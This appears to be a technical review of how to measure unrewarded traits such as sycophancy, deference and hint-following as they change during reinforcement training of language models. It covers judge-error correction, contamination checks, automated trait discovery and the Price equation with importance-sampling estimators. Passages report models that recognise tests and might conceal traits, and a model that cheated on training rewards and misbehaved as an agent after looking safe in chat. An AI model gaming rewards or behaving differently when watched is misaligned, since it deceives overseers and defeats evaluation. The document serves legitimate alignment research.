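If another language model scores the answers, its mistakes affect the trait level. Two numbers describe them for a yes-or-no trait. Sensitivity is the share of answers with the trait that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of answers without the trait that it passes. If T is the true trait level, then

observed rate = sensitivity × T + (1 − specificity) × (1 − T)

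and solving for T gives

T = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In Kaplan's study, the judge passed every correct medical answer in a test set but flagged only 77% of the known harmful ones. It flagged 54% of the answers that the model with the most harmful training gave without reasoning first. The corrected rate is therefore 0.54/0.77, or 70%. The 77% comes from 200 harmful answers, and its margin of error puts the corrected rate between about 65% and 76%.

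Scoring the model with the same judge before and after training cancels only part of the judge's bias, although Kaplan argues that the biases cancel. The observed change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a true rise from 20% to 40% would appear as a rise from 42% to 54%, which is in the right direction but shows only 12 of the 20 points.

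A bigger problem is that the judge's errors can change during training. Lee and colleagues assume that they stay constant, and note that length and style can influence a judge. Suppose 20% of answers are deferential at both checkpoints, but training makes all the answers more polite, and the judge sometimes mistakes politeness for deference. Its sensitivity stays at 0.9 while its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.85:

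- earlier: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 22%
- later: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 30%

The judge's score rises 8 points even though the trait hasn't changed. Correcting the later score with the earlier error rates hardly helps, since the corrected rate is 29%. Reward training often changes the length and tone of answers, so people need to label a sample from a late checkpoint as well as an early one. Lee and colleagues estimate that for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, about 200 labelled answers give a 95% interval less than 10 points wide when the observed rate is 30%.

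The correction also needs a reasonably good judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For example, if sensitivity is 0.6 and specificity is 0.55, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly seven points in the corrected rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge is better than random guessing.

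Running the same judge twice reveals little about its accuracy. Kaplan's classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time on a second pass, but a judge can repeat its mistakes. When Huang, Liu and colleagues scored emotional-support conversations in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), different judges disagreed about 15 times as much as one judge disagreed with itself. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), constant differences between judges, such as one being stricter than another, accounted for over 94% of the variance in benchmark scores.

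A judge's consistent strictness or leniency matters much less for a change between checkpoints than for an absolute level, as long as the same judge scores every checkpoint with the same instructions. For absolute levels, ordinary error bars can be much too narrow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors, which ignore the choice of judge and the phrasing of its instructions, were 53–70% too small. Keeping every answer makes it possible to rescore all the checkpoints, which will be necessary if a hosted judge changes or disappears during a long project.

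### Do the prompts measure the trait?

A precise score is useless if the prompts give the trait no chance to appear. A model can't follow a wrong hint unless the prompt contains one, so Soubki and colleagues included hints in the evaluation even for models trained without them. Averaging over many traits can also hide a change in one of them. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score across seven traits showed no clear movement, although one trait fell by about 18 points. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a 10-point scale for knowing when not to give advice, but only 0.32 points lower on average across nine traits.

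Kaplan's main result shows how much elicitation can depend on the settings. He trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the harmful training lowered the score for turning down extra resources by 1.2 points, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower on the same questions, so a test in the default reasoning mode would have missed nearly all of the change.

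Part of the reason was that, with reasoning on, the comparison model already gave the good answer 97% of the time, which left little room to see an improvement and made small declines harder to see too. Kaplan thinks this explains only part of the 30-point gap. Scores near 100% also vary less, which makes the test look more precise. The smallest shift it could detect was about 3 points with reasoning on and about 8 with reasoning off, even though the change was far easier to see with reasoning off. Scores near zero cause the same problems in reverse.

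One remedy is to run a pilot on the starting model and keep the prompts that elicit the trait sometimes but not always. The pilot answers can't also serve as the baseline, because they were used to select the prompts. Suppose instead that every prompt elicits the trait half the time, and we sample two pilot answers per prompt and keep the prompts where both show it. The selected prompts have a pilot score of 100%, but new answers from the same model will score about 50%. If the new answers came from a later checkpoint, we would wrongly attribute the drop to training.

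Asking a model in a questionnaire whether it would correct a mistaken user is easier than testing it with mistaken users, but training may change what the model says about itself without changing what it does, or the reverse. Kaplan's own questions about resources mostly ask what the model would do, so they share this weakness. He cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model had learned to cheat on its training rewards. After further safety training on chat prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat evaluations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A prompt set meant to measure how a model acts should therefore include at least some prompts that give the model a task to carry out.

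A model may also recognise a test and answer differently from how it would in real use. If this recognition grows during training, the measured trait level can change while behaviour in real use stays the same. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how test-like they seemed. But the more test-like questions about resources showed no larger or smaller changes than the others, and the condition in which models mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, showed no change in behaviour. These results are mildly reassuring about accidental effects, but we can infer little from them about a model that conceals a trait on purpose. Mixing in prompts from real users would make the test harder to recognise.

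Using the same set repeatedly to choose between models also makes its scores misleading. Suppose a team tries 20 training recipes that all produce the same true level of sycophancy, and keeps the one that scores lowest on the 512 prompts. In the earlier example, the noise from sampling two answers per prompt is 1.3 points, so the chosen recipe will typically look about 2.4 points better than it is. Sampling new answers to the same prompts would remove this error, but not any advantage specific to those prompts. To remove that too, the team would need new questions, such as the 1,536 that Soubki and colleagues left unused in their bank. The effect of such selection can be large. When Huang and colleagues searched 40 candidate rating scales for ones that separated models better, the gains on the data used for the search were about eight times too large.

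### Test questions seen in pretraining

Language models learn from web text, which can include published test questions and their solutions. Wu and colleagues checked for this by showing models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used mathematics test, and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text alone. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

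On a newer test, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problem exactly. There was a similar drop between two years of one American mathematics competition, where the Qwen model completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. General mathematical skill can't explain such a sharp drop, so the model had almost certainly seen the older problems.

This matters for reward training because random or deliberately wrong rewards had raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards then improved performance steadily, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers made it collapse. They concluded that the earlier gains came from remembered solutions. The comparison is imperfect because the new problems were pure calculation and the reward gave partial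 credit for close answers. Still, together with the completion test, it is strong evidence that MATH-500 can't show what Qwen2.5 learned from the reward.

Memorization can also distort trait measurements. A model that remembers the answer to a question has less reason to follow a wrong hint or admit uncertainty, so its score may be a poor measure of how it handles unfamiliar questions. Newly generated prompts avoid this problem. The completion test is a quick check for published prompts, but a model that fails to reproduce the text may still have seen it.

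### Finding traits that nobody listed

Every method so far needs someone to name the trait first. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, developed a program called Obj-Disco that searches for traits by comparing answers from successive checkpoints. It needs the saved checkpoints and the reward for each answer, and it builds up a list of plain-language descriptions that together predict the reward:

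1. The program finds prompts where the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. A language model reads the checkpoints' answers to those prompts in training order and describes what is changing, for example "Increase response length and verbosity".
3. Judge models score answers on each proposed description, and the program selects the one that most improves the prediction.
4. The description joins the list if different judges score it consistently and its average score follows a simple curve during training.
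5. The search repeats until it reaches a set limit.

To test Obj-Disco, the team trained a model with GRPO on a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. One of the traits Obj-Disco found was "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", which had a weight of only 0.08 in predicting the reward, compared with 0.35 for specific and clear practical advice. Obj-Disco found a harmful trait of some kind in 20 of 34 trials. A simpler method, which showed a language model a random sample of answers and asked it for the trends, found none.

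A handwritten list of 15 traits did nearly as well as the automated search, with 15 successes in 34 trials. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +38 percentage points, so the trials can't show that the search is better than a good list. The advantage of the search is that nobody has to think of the traits in advance. The intermediate checkpoints also seem to help, though each version had only four trials. The full version found serious problems in three of four, compared with one of four for a version that used only the first and last models.

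Obj-Disco looks for traits that predict the reward, so it can miss side effects that have little connection to it. It also requires a simple curve, which makes it less likely to find traits that spike and then fall back, like some of the animal preferences that Yanagisawa and colleagues tracked. Finally, it relies on language models to propose and score the traits, so their errors carry over into its results.

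A trait on the list is best treated as a hypothesis to test, because the search favours prompts where the reward was hard to explain, and those prompts may exaggerate the trait. To measure how much the trait changed, researchers need to write new prompts for it and sample new answers from the saved checkpoints.

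## The Price equation: why an unrewarded trait moves with the reward

Training can change a trait level in two ways. The model can begin to give different answers, or the same answer can begin to receive a different trait score. The Price equation separates the two. Biologists use it to describe how the average of a characteristic, such as body weight, changes from parents to offspring. Soubki and colleagues derived the same formula for the change in a trait level from one checkpoint to the next.

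### The derivation

Think of each pair of a prompt and a completion as one member of a population. Its share of the population is the weight of the prompt (1/512 if there are 512 evaluation prompts) times the probability that the policy gives that completion. Write E for an average over this population at the earlier checkpoint and E′ for the average at the later one. A pair's trait score is s at the earlier checkpoint and s′ at the later one, and Δs is the difference, s′ − s. The probability ratio ω is the pair's later share divided by its earlier share. The change in the trait level is then:

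1. ΔT = E′[s′] − E[s]
2. ΔT = E[ω s′] − E[s]
3. ΔT = E[ω s] − E[s] + E[ω Δs]
4. ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Line 1 is the later trait level minus the earlier one. Line 2 rewrites the later average as an average over the earlier policy with each pair weighted by ω, so a completion that has become twice as likely counts double. This works only if the earlier policy could have produced every completion that the later one can. Language models give every token some probability, so the condition holds unless the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens.

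Line 3 replaces s′ with s + Δs. Line 4 uses the definition of covariance, Cov(ω, s) = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s]. The later shares add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1 and E[ω]E[s] = E[s].

The selection term, Cov(ω, s), is positive when completions with high trait scores have, on the whole, become more likely. The transmission term, E[ω Δs], is the average change in each completion's score, weighted by the completion's probability at the later checkpoint.

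Suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt, and the trait score is 1 for answers that flatter the user and 0 for the others. One update changes the probabilities like this:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | ω | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 |

The trait level rises from 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.6. The equation gives the same increase. E[ωs] is 0.25 × (1.6 + 0.8) = 0.6, and subtracting the earlier trait level of 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.1.

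The trait level rose even though one of the flattering answers became less likely, because answer 1 added 0.15 and answer 3 subtracted only 0.05. A breakdown like this is useful because it shows which completions account for a change.

### When the same answer gets a new score

If the trait score depends only on the text, the transmission term is zero, because a saved answer keeps the same score at every checkpoint.

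Training can change a score based on the network's internal activations even when the answer stays the same, because it changes the network that produces those activations. Suppose the score is the strength of an internal feature while the network reads the answer, and after the update answer 1 activates the feature at 0.8 instead of 1. The transmission term is 0.25 × 1.6 × (−0.2) = −0.08, so the trait level rises by only 0.02. The weaker activation might mean that the model has less of the trait, or that the network now stores the concept in a slightly different direction from the one the researchers are measuring. Soubki and colleagues say that this ambiguity makes the transmission term hard to interpret, and that researchers may need to refit the measurement at each checkpoint.

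A judge model can also produce a transmission term. If the company that hosts the judge updates it partway through a project, the judge may score the same saved answer differently. Rescoring old answers would reveal this. The judge in the earlier example, which mistakes politeness for deference, doesn't change how it scores a given text, so its errors appear in the selection term and the equation still balances.

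The division into two terms is not the only one possible. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, point out that ω appears in both terms, so a change in selection can affect the transmission term too. They discuss an alternative:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s′) + E[Δs]

In the example with the weaker feature, this version gives 0.07 for selection and −0.05 for transmission, while the original gives 0.10 and −0.08. In both versions, the terms add up to 0.02. But the claim that transmission cancelled 80% of the selection is true only in the original version. This problem doesn't arise with text-only scores, because s′ and s are equal.

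### How the reward enters

The reward affects the trait only through the training update, which determines ω; the reward itself is not a term in the equation. In the GRPO update worked through earlier, suppose that two of the three correct completions flatter the user, as do one of the five wrong ones and four of the eight that the model did not sample. The update then raises flattery from 43.8% to 45.2%. Flattery rises because it is more common among the correct samples than among the wrong ones, the reverse of the hedging example.

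For a trait that is either present or absent, the selection term has a simple form:

Cov(ω, s) = T(1 − T) × (average ω of answers with the trait − average ω of answers without it)

In the four-answer example this is 0.25 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.1. If only 1% of answers had the trait, the same gap of 0.4 would raise the trait level by just 0.4 percentage points. In *Price's equation made clear*, the biologist Andy Gardner (2020) describes the general version, which multiplies the slope of a regression line by the variance of the trait. Gardner says it captures Darwin's basic argument that selection needs both variation in a trait and a link between that trait and reproductive success.

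The equation also shows that variation among answers to the same prompt is necessary under any training method, not just GRPO. The later probabilities of the answers to each prompt add up to 1, so ω averages 1 on every prompt, and differences between prompts contribute nothing to the covariance.

The update also has to carry over from the training prompts to the evaluation prompts. No one rewards answers to the evaluation prompts, so ω on those prompts depends on how the network generalises. A trait could be strongly correlated with reward in training and still not change in the evaluation, or it could change in the evaluation despite a weak correlation in training.

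### Correlated traits in breeding

The equation is named after George Price, who applied it to gene frequencies in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) and also suggested uses outside genetics. For example, if students with higher IQs are more likely to finish a course, the covariance term gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who finish. The transmission term accounts for any change in the students' IQs caused by the course itself.

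Others used a covariance in this way before Price. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the biologist Steven Frank traces similar formulas to Alan Robertson in 1966 and C. C. Li in 1967. According to Frank, Robertson's version grew out of the mathematics of animal breeding.

Breeders had known for much longer that selecting for one trait can change others. Darwin warned that anyone who kept selecting for one peculiarity would almost certainly change other parts of the animal unintentionally. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

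Frank gives a formula for such cases, which biologists have used widely since the 1980s. With ω averaging 1, the part of the change in trait z that comes from selection is

b_z Var(z) + b_y Cov(y, z)

Here y is another trait, b_z is the slope of ω on z with y held fixed, and b_y is the slope of ω on y with z held fixed. For the foxes, y is tameness and z might be floppy ears. If Belyaev paid no attention to ears, b_z is zero, but ears still change if tame foxes tend to have floppier ones. For a language model rewarded by a mechanical check, y could be correctness and z deference, and the change in deference would be trait hitchhiking.

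Soubki and colleagues also illustrate hitchhiking with the long-tailed widowbird, but the example fits less well. In the 1982 experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success, so the long tails seem to have helped cause it. If tail length were purely a hitchhiking trait, lengthening the tails would have made no difference.

### A simulation where the trait has no effect

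With real animals or real models, it is hard to be sure that a trait has no effect on success. In the toy policy of Soubki and colleagues, with its 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, it is certain, because the program computes the reward without using the trait. The program works as follows:

1. It gives each of the 8,192 prompt–action pairs a hidden quality z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
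2. It converts quality into a probability of reward, q = 1/(1 + e^(−αz)), where α controls how much quality matters. Each time the policy takes the action, a random draw with probability q decides whether the reward is 1 or 0.
3. It computes m = μ + γz + √(1 − γ²) ξ for each pair, where ξ is a separate random number from the same normal distribution as z. The action has the trait if m is above zero.
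4. It trains the policy with 2,000 GRPO updates, using 64 prompts and eight sampled actions per prompt each time, with no KL penalty.

The team set μ so that a chosen share p of all pairs had the trait. The policy started with every action equally likely, so the trait level started at about p. Each prompt went through an average of 250 updates, and the team repeated the training with five seeds.

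The number γ controls how closely the trait is tied to quality. When it is positive, good actions have the trait more often than bad ones, and when it is negative, they have it less often. The share of actions with the trait follows from step 3. For example, for good actions with z = 1.5 and bad actions with z = −1.5 it is:

| γ | p = 50%: good actions | p = 50%: bad actions | p = 10%: good actions | p = 10%: bad actions |
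|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 19% | 27% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 19% | 81% | 1% | 27% |

Training moves probability from bad actions to good ones, so the trait level rose when γ was positive and fell when it was negative. Expected reward followed the same curve in every condition because the team kept the quality of every action fixed and changed only which actions had the trait.

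The prevalence p sets the starting level and limits how far the trait can move. If γ were 0.5 and all the probability ended up on actions with z = 1.5, a trait that started at 50% would rise by 31 percentage points, and one that started at 10% would rise by 17. With γ at −0.5, the common trait would fall by 31 points, but the rare one by only about 9. A trait that no action has can't change at all, whatever its supposed link to quality.

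γ is the correlation between quality and the underlying number m, not between the trait and the reward. Turning m into a yes-or-no trait weakens the correlation, so when γ is 0.5, the trait's correlation with quality is about 0.40 if p is 50% and 0.29 if p is 10%. The trait's correlation with the reward is even lower because the reward is partly random.

Even when γ is zero, a trait can drift by chance. Suppose p is 50% and training ends with all the probability on one action per prompt. The final trait level then varies like the share of heads in 512 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as an unrewarded trait whose average selection term over the run isn't zero, so a trait that drifted by chance would count as one. Gardner notes that biologists often remove chance effects by using expected rather than actual reproductive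 success. The equivalent for a language model would be averaging over many training seeds.

### Agreement that could not have failed

In the simulation, the team added up the selection terms from each update and plotted the total next to the measured trait level. The two curves overlap, as they must, because E[ωs] is by definition the later trait level when the score is fixed. The equation would also hold if the team had assigned rewards at random or used supervised fine-tuning with no reward.

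The comparison becomes a real test when the covariance is estimated from a sample. The team drew between 8 and 512 prompt–action pairs for each update, estimated the selection term from them and compared the running total with the exact change. The final total was off by at most 0.52 percentage points with 64 or more pairs per update, and by as much as 2.44 points with fewer. This shows that the estimator works in the toy setting. The team also reports a close match on real language models, which is further evidence about the estimator. A mismatch could come from a bug, a small sample or a score that had changed, but it would not disprove any theory of why the trait moved.

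Calling a change "trait hitchhiking" does not explain why the trait changed. With a text-only score, the selection terms add up to the whole change in the trait level, so every unrewarded text trait that ends training at a different level is a hitchhiker by definition. The trait might have been more common in correct answers, as in the simulation, or it might have raised the reward directly, for example because a learned reward model gives flattery higher scores.

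When γ was changed in the simulation to reverse the link between trait and quality, with the rewards held fixed, the trait moved in the opposite direction. The evidence for a mechanism is this reversal, which the Price equation alone doesn't guarantee.

### The argument in biology

Biologists and philosophers have disagreed for years about how much an identity like this can explain. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but doesn't help a team win.

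Gardner replies that it would help a child who is learning what the game is about. In his view, the equation is a general definition of selection and was not meant to make predictions. A model of a particular population can give an example of selection, but it can't define selection in general.

Frank agrees that the equation is a tautology, and points out that he used the word himself in 1995. He argues that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in different ways, and that a new form can reveal connections that were hard to see. Gardner gives the example of altruism, which some biologists thought evolved because it helped relatives and others thought evolved because it helped groups. The equation can split the same covariance either way, which Gardner takes to show that the two accounts describe the same process.

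Okasha and Otsuka are less convinced that the split identifies group selection. If fast deer survive better than slow deer, a herd with many fast deer will do better than a herd with few, so the covariance between herds is positive even though each deer's speed helps only that deer.

Van Veelen's more technical criticism concerns the regression form of the equation, in which a slope seems to measure a gene's effect on reproduction. *The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen, 2024) gives an example with two parents. One carries the gene and has two offspring, and the other has neither the gene nor any offspring. The slope is 2 and the equation balances, but two individuals are too few to conclude that the gene causes extra offspring. The same caution applies to a single training run, where a trait may have risen because of a few lucky samples.

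A large sample doesn't solve the problem if the equation assumes the wrong shape for the relationship. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen simulated 27,500 parents with genetic scores from 0 to 1, where the expected number of offspring was 1 plus the square of the score. The usual Price equation, which fits a straight line, gave a slope of 0.984, although the true formula has no linear part. A version that includes the square recovered the correct formula almost exactly. Both versions are identities and always balance, so balancing doesn't show which one describes the population properly.

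The straight-line slope also depends on which parents are present. If the scores ran only from 0 to 0.5, the slope would be about 0.5. Training changes the mix of answers at every update, so a slope measured at the start may soon be out of date, which is one reason the equation alone can't forecast the rest of a run. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) makes the general objection most strongly, arguing that the terms lose their meaning when the equation has to cover every possible model.

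Frank answers that any method that starts from the same assumptions has the same limits, so the problem is with particular applications. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than the tone of the debate suggests. Frank and Gardner don't claim that the equation can predict change without further assumptions, and van Veelen doesn't claim that it is false.

For language models, the problem of shape arises only with graded trait scores, because a straight line always fits a trait with two values. The problem of a missing cause affects both kinds of score. In the toy policy with a positive γ, regressing ω on the trait alone would give a positive slope, even though the trait has no effect. The covariance is still safe to use for accounting, which is how Soubki and colleagues describe their method, rather than as forecasting.

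Okasha and Otsuka use a purse of cash to explain the difference between dividing up a total and identifying its causes. Sorting the cash into coins and notes only describes it. How much came from each source is a causal question, and the answer depends on what the purse would hold if one source had paid nothing. Similarly, to say how much of a trait's rise the reward caused, we need to know what would have happened without the reward. A zero covariance between the trait and the reward doesn't settle the question either, because two causes can cancel out. For instance, a reward model might favour a confident tone, while the most confident answers also tend to be wrong, which lowers their reward.

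It can be hard to tell whether a trait improves survival or is only correlated with it. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) used 26 years of records on 3,808 superb fairy-wren nestlings in Canberra. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first four weeks out of the nest. If weight itself were the reason, genes for higher weight should also improve survival. The slope of survival on weight was 0.108 for the birds' actual weights but −0.025 for the genetic part of weight, which suggests that something else, perhaps good conditions in some years, increased both weight and survival. The evidence is not conclusive, because the 95% interval for the genetic slope, −0.19 to 0.107, almost reaches 0.108.

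## Estimating the change from sampled answers and internal features

For a real language model, researchers have to estimate the terms of the Price equation from samples. Soubki and colleagues do this for each pair of checkpoints as follows:

1. Sample completions to the evaluation prompts from the earlier checkpoint.
2. Give each completion a trait score, s.
3. Run each completion through the network at both checkpoints, and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens each time.
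4. Subtract the earlier total from the later one and take the exponential. The result is the completion's probability ratio, ω.
5. Estimate the selection term as the mean of ωs minus the mean of ω times the mean of s.
6. Sample new completions from both checkpoints, subtract the earlier average trait score from the later one, and compare the result with the estimate.

For example, if a completion's log-probability rises from −12.0 to −11.8, ω is e^0.2, or about 1.22, so the completion has become about 22% more likely. If the trait score can change between checkpoints, step 2 requires a score from each, and the mean of ω(s′ − s) estimates the transmission term.

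For a trait scored from text alone, step 6 already measures the whole change. The estimate from ω is still useful because it shows which completions account for the change, and a mismatch between the estimate and the fresh samples can reveal an error in the probabilities. For a score based on internal activations, the procedure also separates selection from transmission.

The estimator worked well in the toy policy, although larger samples did not always reduce the error, since chance errors sometimes cancel. In the arithmetic runs with hints, the team added up 100 estimates per run. Averaged over three seeds, the totals ended within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change in hint-following.

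### Why the sample mean of ω stays in the formula

Over all possible completions ω averages exactly 1, but in a sample it usually doesn't. Suppose every completion has a trait score of 5, so the trait level can't change, and the sample mean of ω happens to be 0.94:

- using the sample mean: 0.94 × 5 − 0.94 × 5 = 0
- using 1 instead: 0.94 × 5 − 1 × 5 = −0.3

The second version gives an estimated fall when none occurred. Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate. We know the expected value of ω, so we can use the error in its sample average to help correct the estimate. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) uses ratios with a known mean of 1 in the same way.

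If the sample mean is far from 1, the estimate also has the wrong scale, and dividing by the mean of ω corrects this:

normalised selection term = Σωs / Σω − mean of s

If the mean is 0.26, for example, the original formula gives only 26% of the normalised value. The transmission term must be divided by the same mean, or the two terms won't add up properly. Normalising introduces some bias, because the estimate becomes a ratio of two sample averages. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) note in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that this bias is negligible in large samples but can be serious in small ones. Soubki and colleagues left the estimate unnormalised for neighbouring checkpoints and normalised it for those further apart.

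### Effective sample size

If a few completions have very large ratios, they dominate the estimate and the rest hardly count. The effective sample size measures how much of the sample is left:

ESS = (Σω)² / Σω²

Suppose four completions have ratios of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The ratios add up to 4 and their squares to 4.8, so the effective sample size is 4²/4.8, or about 3.3. If the ratios were 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, they would still add up to 4, but the effective sample size would be only about 1.2. In one of Owen's examples, a simulation of delays in a software project, 10,000 samples had an effective sample size of just 4.9, and one sample had 43% of the total weight.

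The effective sample size falls as checkpoints move apart, because their probabilities differ more. To see how fast, suppose that log ω follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 after one update. The expected share of the sample that remains is then e^(−variance of log ω). If every update pushes the probabilities in the same direction, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the number of updates. If the updates are unrelated, it grows only with the square root. For 512 completions this gives:

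| Updates between checkpoints | ESS, same direction | ESS, unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 468 | 468 |
| 2 | 357 | 428 |
| 3 | 228 | 391 |
| 6 | 20 | 298 |

Real updates probably fall between the two columns. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that N completions are worth at most N/e^KL effective completions for any distribution, where KL is the divergence of the later policy from the earlier one. A divergence of 2 therefore leaves at most 69 effective completions out of 512. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that an accurate estimate often needs roughly e^KL samples.

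A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose one completion in 1,000 has a ratio of 740 and all the others have 0.26, which makes the true average almost exactly 1. A sample of 512 has a 60% chance of containing none of the rare completions. Its ratios would then all be equal, giving the maximum effective sample size of 512, even though the sample missed most of what the later policy produces. The problem would be visible in the mean of ω, which would be 0.26 instead of about 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest ratio's share of the total, but they give a similar example in which that check fails too. It makes sense to report the mean of ω, the largest share and the effective sample size together.

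### Long completions and altered sampling settings

A completion's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The effective sample size is then about 96% of the actual sample size for completions of 16 tokens, the limit in the arithmetic experiment, and 53% for 256 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a model that reasons before answering, an effective sample size of one would require about 22,000 completions.

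In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using completions from a checkpoint 10 updates old. The effective sample size collapsed before the KL divergence jumped and accuracy dropped sharply. They were studying training stability, but the same ratios would have been useless for measuring a trait.

Some training software instead logs an effective sample size for single tokens. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) points out that length alone doesn't lower this figure, because its calculation never multiplies the ratios along a completion. The per-token figure can therefore look adequate when the figure for whole completions is close to 1. Trait scores usually describe whole completions, so the whole-completion figure is the relevant one.

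Altered sampling settings cause a different problem, because the formula requires the probabilities with which the sampler drew the tokens. Suppose the network gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and the sampler uses top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. If it discards the third, it draws the first 63% of the time instead of 60%. A trait that depends on the third token never appears in the sample, so the estimate would miss any rise in that trait. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by sampling at a temperature of 1 without discarding any tokens.

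The software can also introduce errors. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) explains that the program that generates text and the one that trains the model can assign different probabilities to a token even with the same weights. Converting the sampled tokens to text and back can also change the token sequence. Saving the original token IDs prevents the second problem. A simple test for the first is to recompute the probabilities of some completions at the checkpoint that produced them and divide by the probabilities the sampler recorded. Every ratio should be very close to 1.

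### Fifteen features in a frozen layer

Soubki and colleagues tested the estimator on internal traits in Qwen3.5-2B-Base, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and rewarded only correct answers. The traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few recognisable parts.

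The autoencoder came from *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026). At each token, a layer of this model produces a list of 2,048 numbers. The autoencoder converts the list into 32,768 features, keeps only the 100 most active and approximates the original list from those. Because so few features are active at once, each one often corresponds to something specific. In a related model, the Qwen Team found a feature for Chinese text that was highly active when the model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt, and suppressing the feature stopped this.

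Soubki and colleagues used the features of layer 12, in the middle of the network. A completion's trait score was the feature's highest activation on any token in the completion. They tracked the ten features from the earlier search, of which five correlated positively with reward and five negatively. They also tracked five control features whose correlations with reward were near zero. All 15 features were active in at least 10% of completions before training.

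The team ran 20 updates per run and repeated each run with three seeds. They trained small add-on matrices, called adapters, only in the layers after layer 12. A given completion therefore produced the same layer-12 activations at every checkpoint, which made the transmission term zero. They confirmed at every step that the scores of a fixed set of completions had not changed.

Features with a positive initial correlation generally rose and those with a negative one generally fell. Most of the change happened within three to five updates, although the share of correct answers kept rising. The controls stayed near their starting levels overall, with some temporary changes.

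For each update and each of the ten non-control features, the team compared the estimate from ω with the change measured in fresh samples. The correlation was 0.98 and the slope was 1.02, so the estimates were about right in both size and direction. The effective sample size ranged from 369 to 485 out of 512 and was lowest in the second and third updates, when the policy was changing fastest. Without the first three updates, the correlation was 0.97 and the slope was 1.11.

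This is good evidence that the procedure works for neighbouring checkpoints of a small model. The evidence is weaker than you would expect from 200 comparisons per run, because all the features in a comparison share the same completions, so an unlucky sample can skew many of the estimates at once.

### When every layer can change

In a second experiment, the team put adapters in all 24 layers and kept the other training settings the same. The network could now respond differently to the same completion, so transmission was no longer zero. They measured only every third checkpoint to save computation.

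Between checkpoints 0 and 3, the effective sample size was 11.6, 6.2 and 6.1 in the three runs, and the mean of ω was 0.94, 0.57 and 0.26. The first mean looks fine, even though that sample was equivalent to fewer than 12 completions. The figures were low partly because the checkpoints were more widely spaced and partly because the model learned faster with adapters in every layer. It averaged 31% correct over the first three training batches, compared with 16% in the frozen experiment. By the final pair of checkpoints, 18 and 20, the effective sample size had recovered to around 300.

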